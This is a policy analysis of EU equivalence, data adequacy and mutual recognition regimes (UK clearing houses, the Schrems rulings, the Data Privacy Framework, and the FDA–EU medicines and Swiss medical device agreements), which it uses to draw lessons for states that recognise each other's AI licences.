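| January 2025 | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2028 |

A&O Shearman's *Commission Implementing Decision extends temporary equivalence of UK CCPs* (2025) confirms the dates of the latest period.

European banks depend heavily on London, where the clearing house LCH handles most interest-rate swaps in euros. In a crisis, LCH might demand much more margin from European banks or refuse some of their collateral, and the Bank of England would supervise it with British financial stability in mind. But if the EU suddenly cut off access, its own banks would have to move enormous positions quickly. The Commission's announcement, published by EU Reporter as *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*, says the extension protects financial stability in the short term and gives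 the EU time to reduce its "overreliance" on British clearing houses.

In the meantime, the EU shares supervision with the Bank of England. ESMA has placed LCH and ICE Clear Europe in Tier 2, the category for clearing houses that matter to the EU's financial stability, so it also supervises them. The smaller LME Clear is in Tier 1, where ESMA relies much more on the home regulator. As a last resort, the EU can require a foreign clearing house to serve European firms from a company authorised in the EU.

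A 2024 revision of EMIR also requires many European firms to keep an active account at an EU clearing house, so they can move their business there if necessary. By February 2026 about 500 firms had notified regulators that this rule applied to them (Mondaq's *ESMA Publishes Preliminary Findings On The Active Account Requirement*). ESMA has seen some smaller firms move all their cleared positions to the EU, but only a modest and tentative shift in market share. It plans a full assessment in 2027.

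The Commission can threaten to end Britain's equivalence status, but the threat is weak while European banks have no alternative to British clearing houses, and the Commission has extended the deadline twice. Similarly, a state could not easily withdraw recognition from a foreign AI licence if its hospitals and banks relied on the licensed model. A counterpart to the active account would be a rule that such organisations keep a second model, licensed in another state, tested and ready to use.

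The next decision on London may be harder to make on technical grounds, because the Commission will have to compare two sets of rules that have begun to diverge. The Bank of England has published its own near-final rulebook for clearing houses, to apply by 1 April 2028, three months before the EU's decision expires (Wraight (2026), in *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans*).

### Technical withdrawals and political ones

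A good way to tell a technical decision from a political one is to ask what the foreign regulator could do about it. Canada's regulators knew which rules the EU found inadequate and could have kept their status by passing the amendments they had drafted. American clearing houses could adopt two-day margin for brokers' own positions. No change to Swiss exchange rules would have satisfied the Commission in 2019, because it wanted a treaty on other subjects. The time limits on British clearing houses are harder to classify, because better British rules would not remove them, but they stem from the EU's concern about the financial risk of depending on London.

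The legal form of a decision also affects how easily the Commission can end it. The Commission could let Switzerland's status expire, but to repeal Canada's it had to publish a draft, invite comments and explain its reasons provision by provision. Expiry is also harder to challenge in court because it leaves no decision for judges to annul, as they did with two of the EU's decisions on personal data.

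The European Commission defends its discretion by calling equivalence mainly "a risk management exercise". Markets and foreign rules change, and an outdated finding can bring new risks into the EU. The Commission argues that monitoring makes withdrawal less likely because officials can spot differences early and discuss them. It also says that a country's record on tax, money laundering and sanctions indicates how risky it is to rely on that country.

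That argument is reasonable for money laundering, since a bank in a state that tolerates it may bring criminal money into Europe. It is much weaker for the Swiss treaty, which had little to do with the safety of buying shares in Zurich. Critics mainly complain that firms cannot plan around a permission that may end for reasons unrelated to their conduct or regulation. After the 2019 repeals, people in the derivatives industry worried that Britain would be next (FIA, *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns*, 2019). FIA is a trade association whose members profit from open access, but the worry was reasonable because the EU had just ended Switzerland's status over a treaty.

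In a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets*, Wang (2026) argues that equivalence is a form of "conditional reliance" shaped by both financial stability and the EU's wish to project its regulatory power. Wang describes the EU's approach as integrationist towards Switzerland, defensive towards Britain and negotiationist towards the United States. The British case is the most telling because the quality of the rules cannot explain the EU's decisions. Britain had kept the EU's rules for both clearing houses and share-trading venues, but the EU accepted the clearing houses, on which it depended heavily, and refused the trading venues, on which it depended much less.

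Discretion of this kind would be risky in an agreement on AI licences. If B could stop recognising A's licences over a trade dispute, A's regulator would have less reason to improve its tests or share bad news, because neither would protect its status. B would still want time limits to keep its findings current, but the agreement could make letting recognition expire as demanding as repealing it. B would have to tell A several months in advance which outcomes A's regime no longer achieved, and recognition would continue until B had published those reasons. B could still use an emergency power against a particular model, as Europe did with the 737 MAX.

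Britain and Switzerland instead signed a treaty, the Berne Financial Services Agreement, in December 2023. In it, each country recognises that the other's laws achieve equivalent outcomes in the sectors covered. Each sector has its own annex, and the two countries can add or remove annexes as their laws change (Mondaq's *The Berne Financial Services Agreement (BFSA) Between Switzerland And The UK*). The agreement took more than two years to negotiate and another two to take effect, in January 2026.

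## EU adequacy decisions on personal data

The European Commission has much less freedom over personal data than over finance. When it accepts a country's data protection as adequate, judges check closely whether that country protects Europeans' data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has struck down two of the Commission's decisions on the United States, and an appeal about the third is pending.

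Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's address or an employee's salary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending it outside the EU, because a company could otherwise escape European law by moving its servers. Once the European Commission issues an adequacy decision for a country, personal data can move there as it would within the EU. A German retailer, for example, can let a Japanese firm process its customer records without asking a regulator for permission.

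### How the Commission decides

Article 45, in the GDPR's *CHAPTER V Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, sets the criteria. The Commission must consider:

- the country's laws and how they work in practice, including respect for human rights, government access to data, and people's ability to enforce their rights;
- whether an independent authority enforces the data protection rules;
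- the country's international commitments.

The Commission first proposes a decision. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, then gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the proposal before the Commission can adopt it, as the University of Groningen's *Adequacy decisions* explains. Neither the board nor the European Parliament can block a decision, and the Commission adopted its latest decision on the United States against the Parliament's advice.

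Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, lists fifteen countries and territories with adequacy decisions. A decision can cover only some of a country's organisations. Canada's applies only to those under its federal law on commercial data, and the United States' applies only to companies certified under a special scheme.

The Commission must monitor each country and formally review its decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, without retroactive effect, and start talks with the country. The Commission rarely has to do this. In January 2024 it finished reviewing eleven decisions it had made under an older law, and kept them all.

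Without an adequacy decision, a company can still send data abroad under standard contractual clauses. These are Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises European levels of protection. Multinational groups can adopt binding corporate rules instead.

### What essential equivalence demands

The CJEU defined the test in *Schrems* (2015), a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user. A foreign country need not offer protection identical to the EU's, but it must in fact ensure protection that is "essentially equivalent". Its methods may differ from European ones if they prove effective in practice, so the Commission has to examine both the rules and how the country applies them.

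The adequacy test has some fixed requirements, although it sounds outcomes-based. The law must limit government access to what is strictly necessary, through clear and precise rules. People must also be able to go to an independent tribunal. The Court treated general government access to the content of communications, and the absence of any legal remedy, as violations of the essence of fundamental rights. A country therefore could not make up for either with excellent rules on advertising or data breaches.

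The Court also reduced the Commission's discretion, because data protection is a fundamental right and a wrong decision affects many people. Judges must review adequacy decisions strictly. The Commission must check them periodically and whenever new evidence raises doubts about them.

This review mostly guards against adequacy decisions that are too lenient. People whose data goes to a poorly protected country can complain and bring the decision before the Court, but a country that the Commission has unfairly ignored has no comparable remedy because it has no right to a decision. A court might review the recognition of AI licences just as strictly if state B's constitution protected its residents against the dangers involved. Otherwise, judges would probably defer to the government, as they largely do in finance.

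### Safe Harbour

The Commission has accepted the United States three times:

| Decision | In force | Where Europeans could complain about American surveillance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | Nowhere | Invalid |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Invalid |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | A special review court in the executive branch | Upheld in 2025; appeal pending |

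Under Safe Harbour, American companies publicly promised to follow a list of privacy principles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could act against companies that broke the promise. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had signed up.

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much data American agencies were collecting from internet companies. Schrems asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

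The Commission wrote in November 2013 that many companies certified under Safe Harbour did not fully follow its principles, and that all the companies in the surveillance programme PRISM appeared to be certified. It concluded that Safe Harbour could not continue as it was. But revoking it would hurt the companies that used it, so the Commission left it in force and opened talks with the United States. Two years later, the talks had not produced a replacement.

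On 6 October 2015 the Court declared the decision invalid, mainly because the principles bound companies but not the American government, and national security requirements overrode them. The Commission had not found that American law limited surveillance of Europeans or gave them a remedy against it. The FTC could not help them, because its powers covered only commercial disputes. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the principles themselves were good enough.

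A licensing state could easily make the same mistake with AI. State A might require its developers to guard their models' weights and stop the models from helping with cyberattacks, but exempt anything its intelligence agencies ask for. If State B examined only the developers' duties, it would miss the exemption.

The judgment took effect at once. In a statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *DPAs ready to take enforcement action if no solution found*, the European regulators' joint group, the Article 29 Working Party (2015), called any transfer still taking place under Safe Harbour unlawful. It said that companies could still use contractual clauses and binding corporate rules, and threatened coordinated enforcement if the EU and the United States found no solution by the end of January 2016. This gave companies an informal grace period of three and a half months, although regulators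 could still investigate individual complaints. Hamburg's regulator later fined three companies that had been slow to switch, including Adobe and Unilever, about €10,000 each.

Switching to contracts did little to protect anyone from surveillance, because a contract between two companies doesn't bind the National Security Agency. The regulators acknowledged that the existing transfer tools did not solve that problem.

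### Privacy Shield

The replacement, Privacy Shield, started in July 2016. It included an ombudsperson to whom Europeans could complain and written American assurances about the limits of surveillance. National security still took priority over the privacy principles.

Schrems meanwhile changed his complaint to challenge Facebook's use of contractual clauses. The CJEU examined the Privacy Shield decision in the same case and declared it invalid on 16 July 2020. This time the Commission had made detailed findings about American law, so the judges assessed whether those findings were right.

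The Court found two main defects. The first was that American law did not limit surveillance of Europeans to what was strictly necessary. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person, and a presidential order allows further collection outside the United States. The second was the lack of a remedy. The ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal, and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies, so the office was no substitute for a tribunal.

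Until that day, national regulators had to accept the Commission's finding. The CJEU (2020) explained that they could investigate a complaint and take their doubts to a court, but could not stop a transfer under Privacy Shield on the ground that they thought American surveillance law inadequate. An AI regulator in the same position could have to admit A's models until a court ruled, even if it believed A's tests were worthless. In Schrems' case, about seven years passed between his first complaint and the second judgment. An emergency power like the one in aviation would spare the regulator that wait.

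The Court refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transitional period. It reasoned that there was no legal vacuum because the GDPR still allowed some transfers without an adequacy decision, such as those made with a person's explicit consent. By contrast, aviation firms get notice, and some finance decisions have a known end date. On the day of the judgment, a Facebook lawyer told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the company was studying the ruling and looked forward to guidance from regulators.

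Contractual clauses remained valid, but every company that used them now had to judge whether the law of the receiving country allowed the recipient to comply with the clauses, and stop sending data if it did not. Thousands of companies, many of them small, therefore had to assess American surveillance law, which the Commission had twice assessed incorrectly.

Most of the companies kept sending data to the United States. In May 2023, the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing its transfers under contractual clauses, and gave it about five months to suspend further transfers. The Commission adopted a new adequacy decision on the United States in July, before that deadline and ten years after the first complaint, so Facebook never had to stop sending Europeans' data there.

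The absence of a transition thus created legal risk more than it interrupted business. Public bodies can face that risk too. In January 2025 the EU's lower court, the General Court, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a German man because the Commission's website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States in 2022, when no adequacy decision was in force. Satish (2026), in *Third Time's the Charm?*, suggests the ruling may make large class actions possible if the Court strikes down another decision.

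AI licences would have no natural equivalent of contractual clauses. If a court annulled B's recognition of A's licences, every model that depended on it would immediately be on the market without a licence, and hospitals or banks might have to turn it off. B's licensing law could prevent this by giving each of these models a temporary B licence, perhaps for six months, unless B's regulator considers the model dangerous. The developer would use that time to apply for a full licence.

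### The Data Privacy Framework and Latombe

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limits American intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. It also created a two-stage complaints procedure. An officer in the intelligence community investigates first, and the complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. The Commission adopted its third decision, on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on 10 July 2023. More than 3,700 organisations had joined the framework by November 2026.

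Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, soon asked the General Court to annul the decision. Allioui (2025) writes in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe also sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025.

His appeal contests four parts of the judgment, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) summarises:

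- The General Court found the rules on appointing and dismissing the review court's judges compatible with independence. The attorney general can dismiss them, but only for cause.
- It did not matter that an executive order, rather than a statute, had created the review court. The General Court asked whether the text contained enough safeguards, whatever its form.
- American agencies did not need permission from an independent authority before collecting data in bulk, because judicial review afterwards was enough.
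- The president's power to update the purposes of bulk collection, even secretly, did not make American protection inadequate.

Latombe's argument about the executive order is reasonable, because a president can revoke the order without Congress, which would also end the judges' protection against dismissal. But essential equivalence allows a foreign country to use different methods if they work, though there is very little evidence so far on whether this one does. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that Europeans had filed only two complaints with the review court by May 2026, but Europeans who don't know that an agency collected their data have little reason to complain.

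After the judgment, companies could continue as before. Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. Scott reported that the judges would hear arguments at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and the appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026.

Even if Latombe loses, the framework may still be open to challenge. Max Noll's Verfassungsblog essay *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) points out that the General Court judged the decision on the facts as they stood in 2023. In 2015, the CJEU held that judges must also consider what has happened since a decision was adopted. A new complaint that reached the CJEU through a national court could therefore rely on events in the United States since 2025.

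### Changes at the American watchdogs

The American bodies that matter most here are the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Board reviews how intelligence agencies treat people's data, including how the new complaints procedure works, and the FTC enforces companies' promises.

In January 2025 President Trump removed three Democrats from the five-member oversight board. Satish writes that the board lost its quorum, which disrupted its annual review of the complaints procedure. Two of the three sued. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer told a federal appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president.

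The board is still doing some work. Its staff published a long report on section 702 in spring 2026, and The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes it favourably. The report found that over 99% of the agencies' targeting decisions complied with the rules, and that the FBI's searches for Americans in the data had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. This oversight is useful, but the fall in searches protects Americans, and a European court would want to know how the agencies treat Europeans.

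The change at the FTC may be more serious. Trump fired two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although a 1914 law let a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that this protection was unconstitutional. The European Commission had relied on that protection in its 2023 decision when it described the FTC as independent.

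The next day, the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, wrote to the Commission in *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026). The group asked for an orderly withdrawal and threatened to sue, according to PPC Land. A month later, the European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to assess the ruling closely. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Board's chair, Talus, noted that an independent authority is one of the criteria in Article 45.

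The officials in charge are calm in public. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect, because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and most complaints end long before they reach it. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the assessment continues, but the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side, not government access to data. Both spoke at a conference described in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

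Klingvall is right that both earlier decisions failed over government access to personal data. But the CJEU has also held that, within the EU, authorities supervising private companies must be free from government influence. Greenstein shows that the FTC can still act against a company, but this does not fully address the doubt about whether it would act against one that the president wanted to protect.

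An opinion article published by IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning does not undermine the Data Protection Review Court. Noll agrees, because the executive branch itself, rather than Congress, limited the president's power over that court. He suggests that Trump could use a similar executive order to restore the FTC's independence for European data, but thinks this is unlikely. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August but had not filed it by 19 November.

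The Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* changed no American privacy rule, so a line-by-line comparison of data protection rules would have missed it. Similarly, State A could keep every test and threshold in its AI licensing law while a new president gained the power to fire the officials who refuse licences. If State B had accepted A's licences because it trusted those officials, it would need to reopen its decision.

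### Japan, Britain and Brazil

Japan closed the gaps in its law before the Commission accepted it. Its data protection law left out some protections that Europeans had at home, so its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, adopted binding supplementary rules for data from the EU. For example:

- Japanese law gave people no right of access to data that a company would delete within six months. The supplementary rules gave Europeans that right.
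- Companies had to treat European data on sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive, which ordinary Japanese law did not require.
- A company that sent the data on to a third country had to ensure comparable protection there or obtain the person's consent.

Japan's government also gave written assurances about access to personal data by its police and security agencies, and set up a complaints procedure. On 23 January 2019 the Commission and the Japanese regulator accepted each other's systems in two legally separate equivalence decisions. South Korea later used supplementary rules too.

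This method lets a country meet the EU's demands without rewriting its law for everybody, but companies must track which data came from Europe, and Japanese citizens may have weaker rights than foreigners. Japan has since also removed the six-month exception for its own citizens. State A could similarly close some gaps with B with a short set of binding rules for models that developers sell in B. This doesn't work for the security of the weights, because a thief who steals them in A can use them to harm people in B even if the developer never sold the model there.

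Britain started with rules almost identical to the EU's. The Commission accepted them as adequate in June 2021 but set the decision to end on 27 June 2025, because it expected Britain to change its law after Brexit. Britain was then the only country whose adequacy decision had an end date. Parliament was still debating a new data law as that date approached, so the Commission extended the decision by six months to examine the final text. In December 2025 it renewed the decision until 27 December 2031.

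The end date required the Commission to justify continued acceptance, whereas for most countries it can let a decision run until someone produces evidence against it. Unlike the Swiss deadline in finance, the British one was clearly linked to the law under review. The extension also shows that a deadline works best if officials can move it by a few months when a new law arrives at an awkward time.

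The Commission's newest adequacy decisions cover the European Patent Organisation (July 2025) and Brazil (January 2026). The European Patent Organisation was the first international organisation to receive one. Brazil recognised the EU's data protection as adequate in return. Brazil has a general data protection law similar to the GDPR, so it and the EU had fewer differences to reconcile than the EU and the United States did.

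### Whether the EU applies a double standard

American officials and lawyers have long complained that the EU examines their surveillance laws more closely than those of its own members. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the GDPR does not apply to their intelligence agencies' work. An Austrian company can send data to France without anyone first checking what French intelligence may do with it, but the Commission must examine American surveillance in detail before the company can rely on an adequacy decision to send the same data to the United States.

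The European reply is that judges do review member states' laws, but by another route. In 2020 the CJEU ruled against French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications. Belgium passed a new law in 2022, and five legal actions against it followed. In September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court, proposed in a non-binding opinion that several of the new law's rules be found contrary to EU law, according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He objected that the law covered a very broad set of data without properly distinguishing between categories, and let companies decide some of what they kept and for how long.

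EU members also answer to the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, for what their intelligence agencies do. In 2021 that court held that an independent body must authorise bulk interception at the outset. The General Court did not require the same of the United States in *Latombe*. On that point, Europe currently treats American agencies more leniently than its own, which is partly why Latombe appealed.

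EU member states and the United States are still treated differently in two ways. The CJEU can review a member state's law that makes telecoms companies keep or hand over data, but if the state's own agency taps a cable directly, that falls largely outside EU law. The consequences of losing in court also differ, because France must change its law after a ruling against its surveillance but other Europeans can keep sending data there, whereas a ruling against American surveillance removes the legal basis for thousands of companies' transfers the same day. Critics who allege a double standard therefore have a weak case that member states escape scrutiny, but a stronger one about what happens after they fail it.

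The European benchmark may also become less strict. Szpunar suggested that member states could sometimes require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if strict technical barriers stopped anyone from combining the categories of data. If the Court agreed, foreign countries could argue for the same freedom, because they must offer protection essentially equivalent to what EU law currently guarantees.

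A state that recognised another state's AI licences would probably face a similar accusation. If B demanded that A's regulator inspect military AI laboratories while B exempted its own, A could fairly object. B could answer the objection more convincingly if it first assessed its own regime with the questions it planned to send to A and published the results.

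## Agreements that recognise inspectors: medicines, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Recognising another country's inspectors requires much less than adopting an EU adequacy decision, for which the EU has to judge the other country's courts, surveillance laws and regulators. The recognising state keeps its own rules and relies on a foreign body only to check whether a company follows them, or to report what it found. If state B recognised state A's AI inspectors, A's inspectors would visit the developer, and B would use their report to decide whether to license the model.

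The United States and the EU took from 1998 to 2019 to agree to recognise each other's medicines inspectors, even though this ought to be the easiest kind of recognition to negotiate, since neither side gives up any rules.

Medicine regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers areas including raw materials, production controls and laboratory testing. If a factory sells in both the US and Europe, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a European regulator could each inspect it for much the same things.

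### Why the first medicines agreement failed

The 1998 agreement between the United States and the European Community did not require either side to accept the other's standards. One of its six annexes, on medicine factories, gave the FDA three years from December 1998 to decide whether each of the 15 member states had a regulatory system equivalent to the American one. The two sides never fully implemented it, according to the European Medicines Agency's guide *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

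The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's preparations in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (1999). The annex listed about 30 criteria, from the power to take samples to the training of inspectors. Eight months into the three-year period, the FDA had not decided how to apply them. Its officials admitted that they had not identified which features of their own system a foreign one would need. They expected the work to cost about $10 million and take about 125 staff-years, and they planned to make no final judgements until the end of the period so that they could treat all the countries alike.

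The FDA defined GMP as a set of legal requirements, while the Europeans defined it as a part of quality assurance. The two sides settled this by keeping both definitions. PharmTech, a trade magazine, describes two problems that were harder to resolve: how far to protect companies' confidential information, and whether every national regulator in the EU was competent. The second became more difficult in 2004, when ten more countries joined the EU.

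An AI regulator could easily get stuck where the FDA did in 1999. B's officials have to write down what makes their own inspectors good enough before they can judge A's, and a new regulator may never have done that.

### What changed in 2017

A 2012 US law let the FDA recognise foreign inspections if it found the foreign authority capable of meeting American requirements (FDA's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*). From 2014, the FDA sent experts to watch the Europeans audit each other's inspectorates. In March 2017, a joint committee replaced the old annex with a new one (EUR-Lex's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017)).

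Under the amended annex of 2017, the FDA asks whether a foreign authority is "capable", while the EU still asks whether the FDA is "equivalent". The new word probably mattered less than it seems. The consumer group Public Citizen quoted the 1998 definition of equivalence in a letter to the FDA, and it already required only that the two systems be "sufficiently comparable" for inspection reports to be useful. The practical changes look more important. The FDA could use audits that the Europeans were carrying out anyway, accept countries one at a time, and work from seven criteria instead of about 30. A capable authority:

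- has the legal power to inspect factories against a GMP standard;
- manages conflicts of interest ethically;
- can evaluate and reduce risks;
- keeps appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory;
- has sufficient resources and uses them;
- employs trained inspectors who can spot practices that may harm patients;
- can act to protect the public from poor-quality medicines.

These criteria concern what an authority can do, so a country could not meet them just by copying the American rules. State A in the earlier example, which copied B's statute but employed only four inspectors, would probably fail on resources.

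Each national authority sent the FDA evidence that included a report of an audit the FDA had been free to observe, four inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors who wrote them, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, and a list of the country's factories. The FDA had to decide within 70 days of having the documents in English. If it rejected an authority, it had to explain what the authority should correct, and the EU could ask for a reassessment.

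The FDA had two teams to assess 28 authorities. If each assessment had taken the full 70 days, the work would have taken 980 days, but the deadlines for the first files and the last decisions were only 925 days apart. An AI regulator with one team working at the same pace would need almost four years to assess 20 foreign counterparts, and its first findings would be out of date by then.

### Deadlines and the last acceptance

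The annex set five deadlines for the FDA to assess the European authorities, and the FDA met them all. If it had missed the last, 15 July 2019, despite receiving the Europeans' files on time, the annex would have ended automatically. PharmTech's *FDA to Recognize Inspections from EU Drug Authorities* (2017) lists the first eight authorities that the FDA accepted, including the British one, all from 1 November 2017. The FDA accepted Germany's authority on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, on 11 July.

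The FDA eventually accepted every authority, so it is unclear how strict its assessments were. The expiry date gave it a reason to work quickly but not to be lenient, because a rejection would also have counted as a completed assessment. Another clause did give American manufacturers who exported to Europe an interest in a complete set of approvals. European importers normally had to retest each batch of medicine from the United States, and the annex lifted that duty only once the FDA had recognised all 28 authorities. There was also political pressure, since the European announcement in WiredGov's *EU-U.S. trade talks* (2019) presented the last acceptance as part of a trade agenda that Presidents Juncker and Trump had agreed a year before.

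Another, innocent explanation is that the FDA had been watching European audits for years and the authorities could correct weaknesses before they sent their files, as states do before they receive a Basel grade. The FDA's written assessments would show which explanation is better.

### How a host uses a foreign inspection

Accepting a report under the 2017 annex means relying on its factual findings. If French inspectors report that a company skipped a sterility test, the FDA decides what follows under American rules. The inspectors do not have to apply American law or decide whether the factory passes. This avoids much of the difficulty that Foster saw in finance, where a home regulator would have to enforce all of the host's rules.

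The annex also gives the host several ways to check or refuse what it receives:

| Situation | What the host may do |
|---|---|
| It wants to see an existing report | Ask for it, and receive it within 30 days |
| The report leaves a question open | Ask for a new inspection on precise issues, and receive an answer within 15 days on whether the authority will do it |
| The report is inconsistent, or defects turn up in the medicine | Refuse the report, with reasons |
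| It wants to look for itself | Inspect the factory after written notice, though this should be exceptional |
| It has lost confidence in one authority | Suspend that authority alone, with written reasons |

After a suspension, the host still accepts the authority's earlier reports unless it sees a danger to health or safety. Each European authority must also undergo an audit every five to six years to keep its recognition, and the FDA may observe the audit.

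Much of this would suit inspections of how securely developers keep AI models' weights. A's inspectors could record how many employees can copy the weights, whether the developer logs each access, and what happened in the last attempted break-in. B would then apply its own rule, even if that rule were stricter than A's. The method works less well for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the result depends heavily on how the testers question the model and how long they try. B can learn little from a report that testers failed to get help with a biological weapon unless it also knows how good the testers were.

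Medicines inspectorates change slowly, so auditing them every five or six years may be adequate. AI inspectorates would need audits far more often, because a testing team can lose its best people to a developer in a few months, and methods that worked on last year's models may fail to detect the capabilities of newer ones.

### Inspections avoided

In the two years to December 2019, the FDA put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports, according to *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019). Abdoo was the FDA's associate commissioner for global policy. European authorities carried out another 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA carried out 14 for them. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the agreement let the FDA cut its routine inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019.

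Later figures are harder to interpret. The FDA's yearly reports on drug quality count a record 198 inspections by foreign partners in fiscal 2024 (GMP Publishing's *FDA*) but only 61 in fiscal 2025 (FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*). Yet the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* to Congress counts 368 recognised routine inspections in the EU alone in fiscal 2025. This report covers more kinds of product, including animal medicines, but that probably does not explain a sixfold difference. It also counts 199 routine inspections that the FDA itself carried out in the EU. Some of these were at medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover, so the number does not show how much duplication remains.

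Even perfect counts would measure only the work saved, not whether European inspectors find as many problems as American ones would. Abdoo acknowledged that an expert committee the FDA had asked to study such agreements found a surprising lack of data on their successes and difficulties. A simple test would be for the FDA to reinspect a random sample of factories soon after European inspections and compare the findings. A host state could likewise retest a few AI models that foreign inspectors had already examined.

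The agreement proved useful during the pandemic, when the FDA paused many of its inspections (GAO). According to RAPS, FDA officials told GAO that only the agency's own inspections and European regulators' reports could meet its legal duty to inspect factories routinely. The FDA also used reports from members of a wider group of inspectorates, but it would still have to visit those factories later.

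The two sides have since slowly widened the agreement. They added veterinary medicines in May 2023. The FDA had accepted 16 member states by then, and it finished assessing the rest three years later. Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely, case by case, on the FDA's inspections of factories outside the United States. Human vaccines were still excluded in June 2026, although the annex had required the joint committee to consider them by July 2022.

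### The Swiss medical device agreement

The EU and Switzerland recognised each other's certificates for medical devices under a wider agreement on product testing. Once a Swiss conformity assessment body had certified a hip implant, the manufacturer could sell it throughout the EU. Unlike the medicines annex, this arrangement required the two sides to have equivalent rules.

On 26 May 2021 a new EU regulation replaced the directives on which the device chapter was based. The two sides had not updated the chapter, so it stopped applying to devices under the new regulation that day. The EU did not have to find fault with any Swiss certificate or publish a decision withdrawing recognition.

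Switzerland had written the new EU requirements into its own ordinance, according to Casus Consulting, a firm that advises manufacturers, so its rules were not the obstacle either. The Commission refused a full update because Switzerland had not agreed to the framework treaty, which was also why the Swiss stock exchange lost its status. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) called this "fundamentally a level playing field issue". The Commission wanted Switzerland to accept common rules on state aid, dispute settlement and the adoption of new EU law as a condition of keeping its access to the single market.

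In March 2021, the Commission offered to keep existing Swiss certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but it would not extend the agreement to new certificates without substantial progress from Switzerland (European Commission's *Message EU Switzerland MRA Information from the Commission* (2021)). The two sides did not agree on this in time. On 26 May, the day the chapter stopped applying, the Swiss government ended the treaty talks, partly over wage protection and state aid.

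What a Swiss manufacturer had to do next depended on who had certified its product:

- If a Swiss body had issued the certificate, the EU no longer accepted it, and the manufacturer needed a new one from a body in the EU.
- If an EU body had issued the certificate, it stayed valid, but the manufacturer had to appoint a representative in the EU.
- New devices of medium or high risk needed a certificate from an EU body from the start.

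Manufacturers also had to meet the EU's registration and labelling rules. Tests for blood and other samples came under a separate regulation, and their part of the chapter lapsed exactly a year later (Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission* (2022)).

### Switzerland's response and the new treaty

Switzerland chose not to retaliate. A week before the lapse, its government amended the device ordinance to keep accepting existing certificates from EU bodies and to give EU manufacturers extra time to appoint a Swiss representative. Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021) records that the changes took effect on the day of the lapse. Switzerland had gained by keeping European share-trading venues out, but keeping European medical devices out would mainly have hurt Swiss patients.

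Switzerland could protect its supply of devices by acting alone, but it could not protect its manufacturers' access to the EU. A state with no frontier developer could likewise keep foreign models available by unilaterally accepting foreign test results.

The lapse harmed safety as well as trade. Swiss authorities have no access to the EU's device database, according to ECA Academy, a training organisation. If an AI agreement ended the same way, regulators might lose access to each other's incident reports just when they could no longer rely on each other's checks. The agreement could provide for regulators to keep exchanging safety warnings after recognition stops.

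The EU and Switzerland finished negotiating a new package of treaties in December 2024 that would restore recognition for medical devices. Chambers and Partners (2026) reported in February that the two sides planned to sign it in March. The package will take effect only after the Swiss parliament and, if there is a referendum, Swiss voters approve it.

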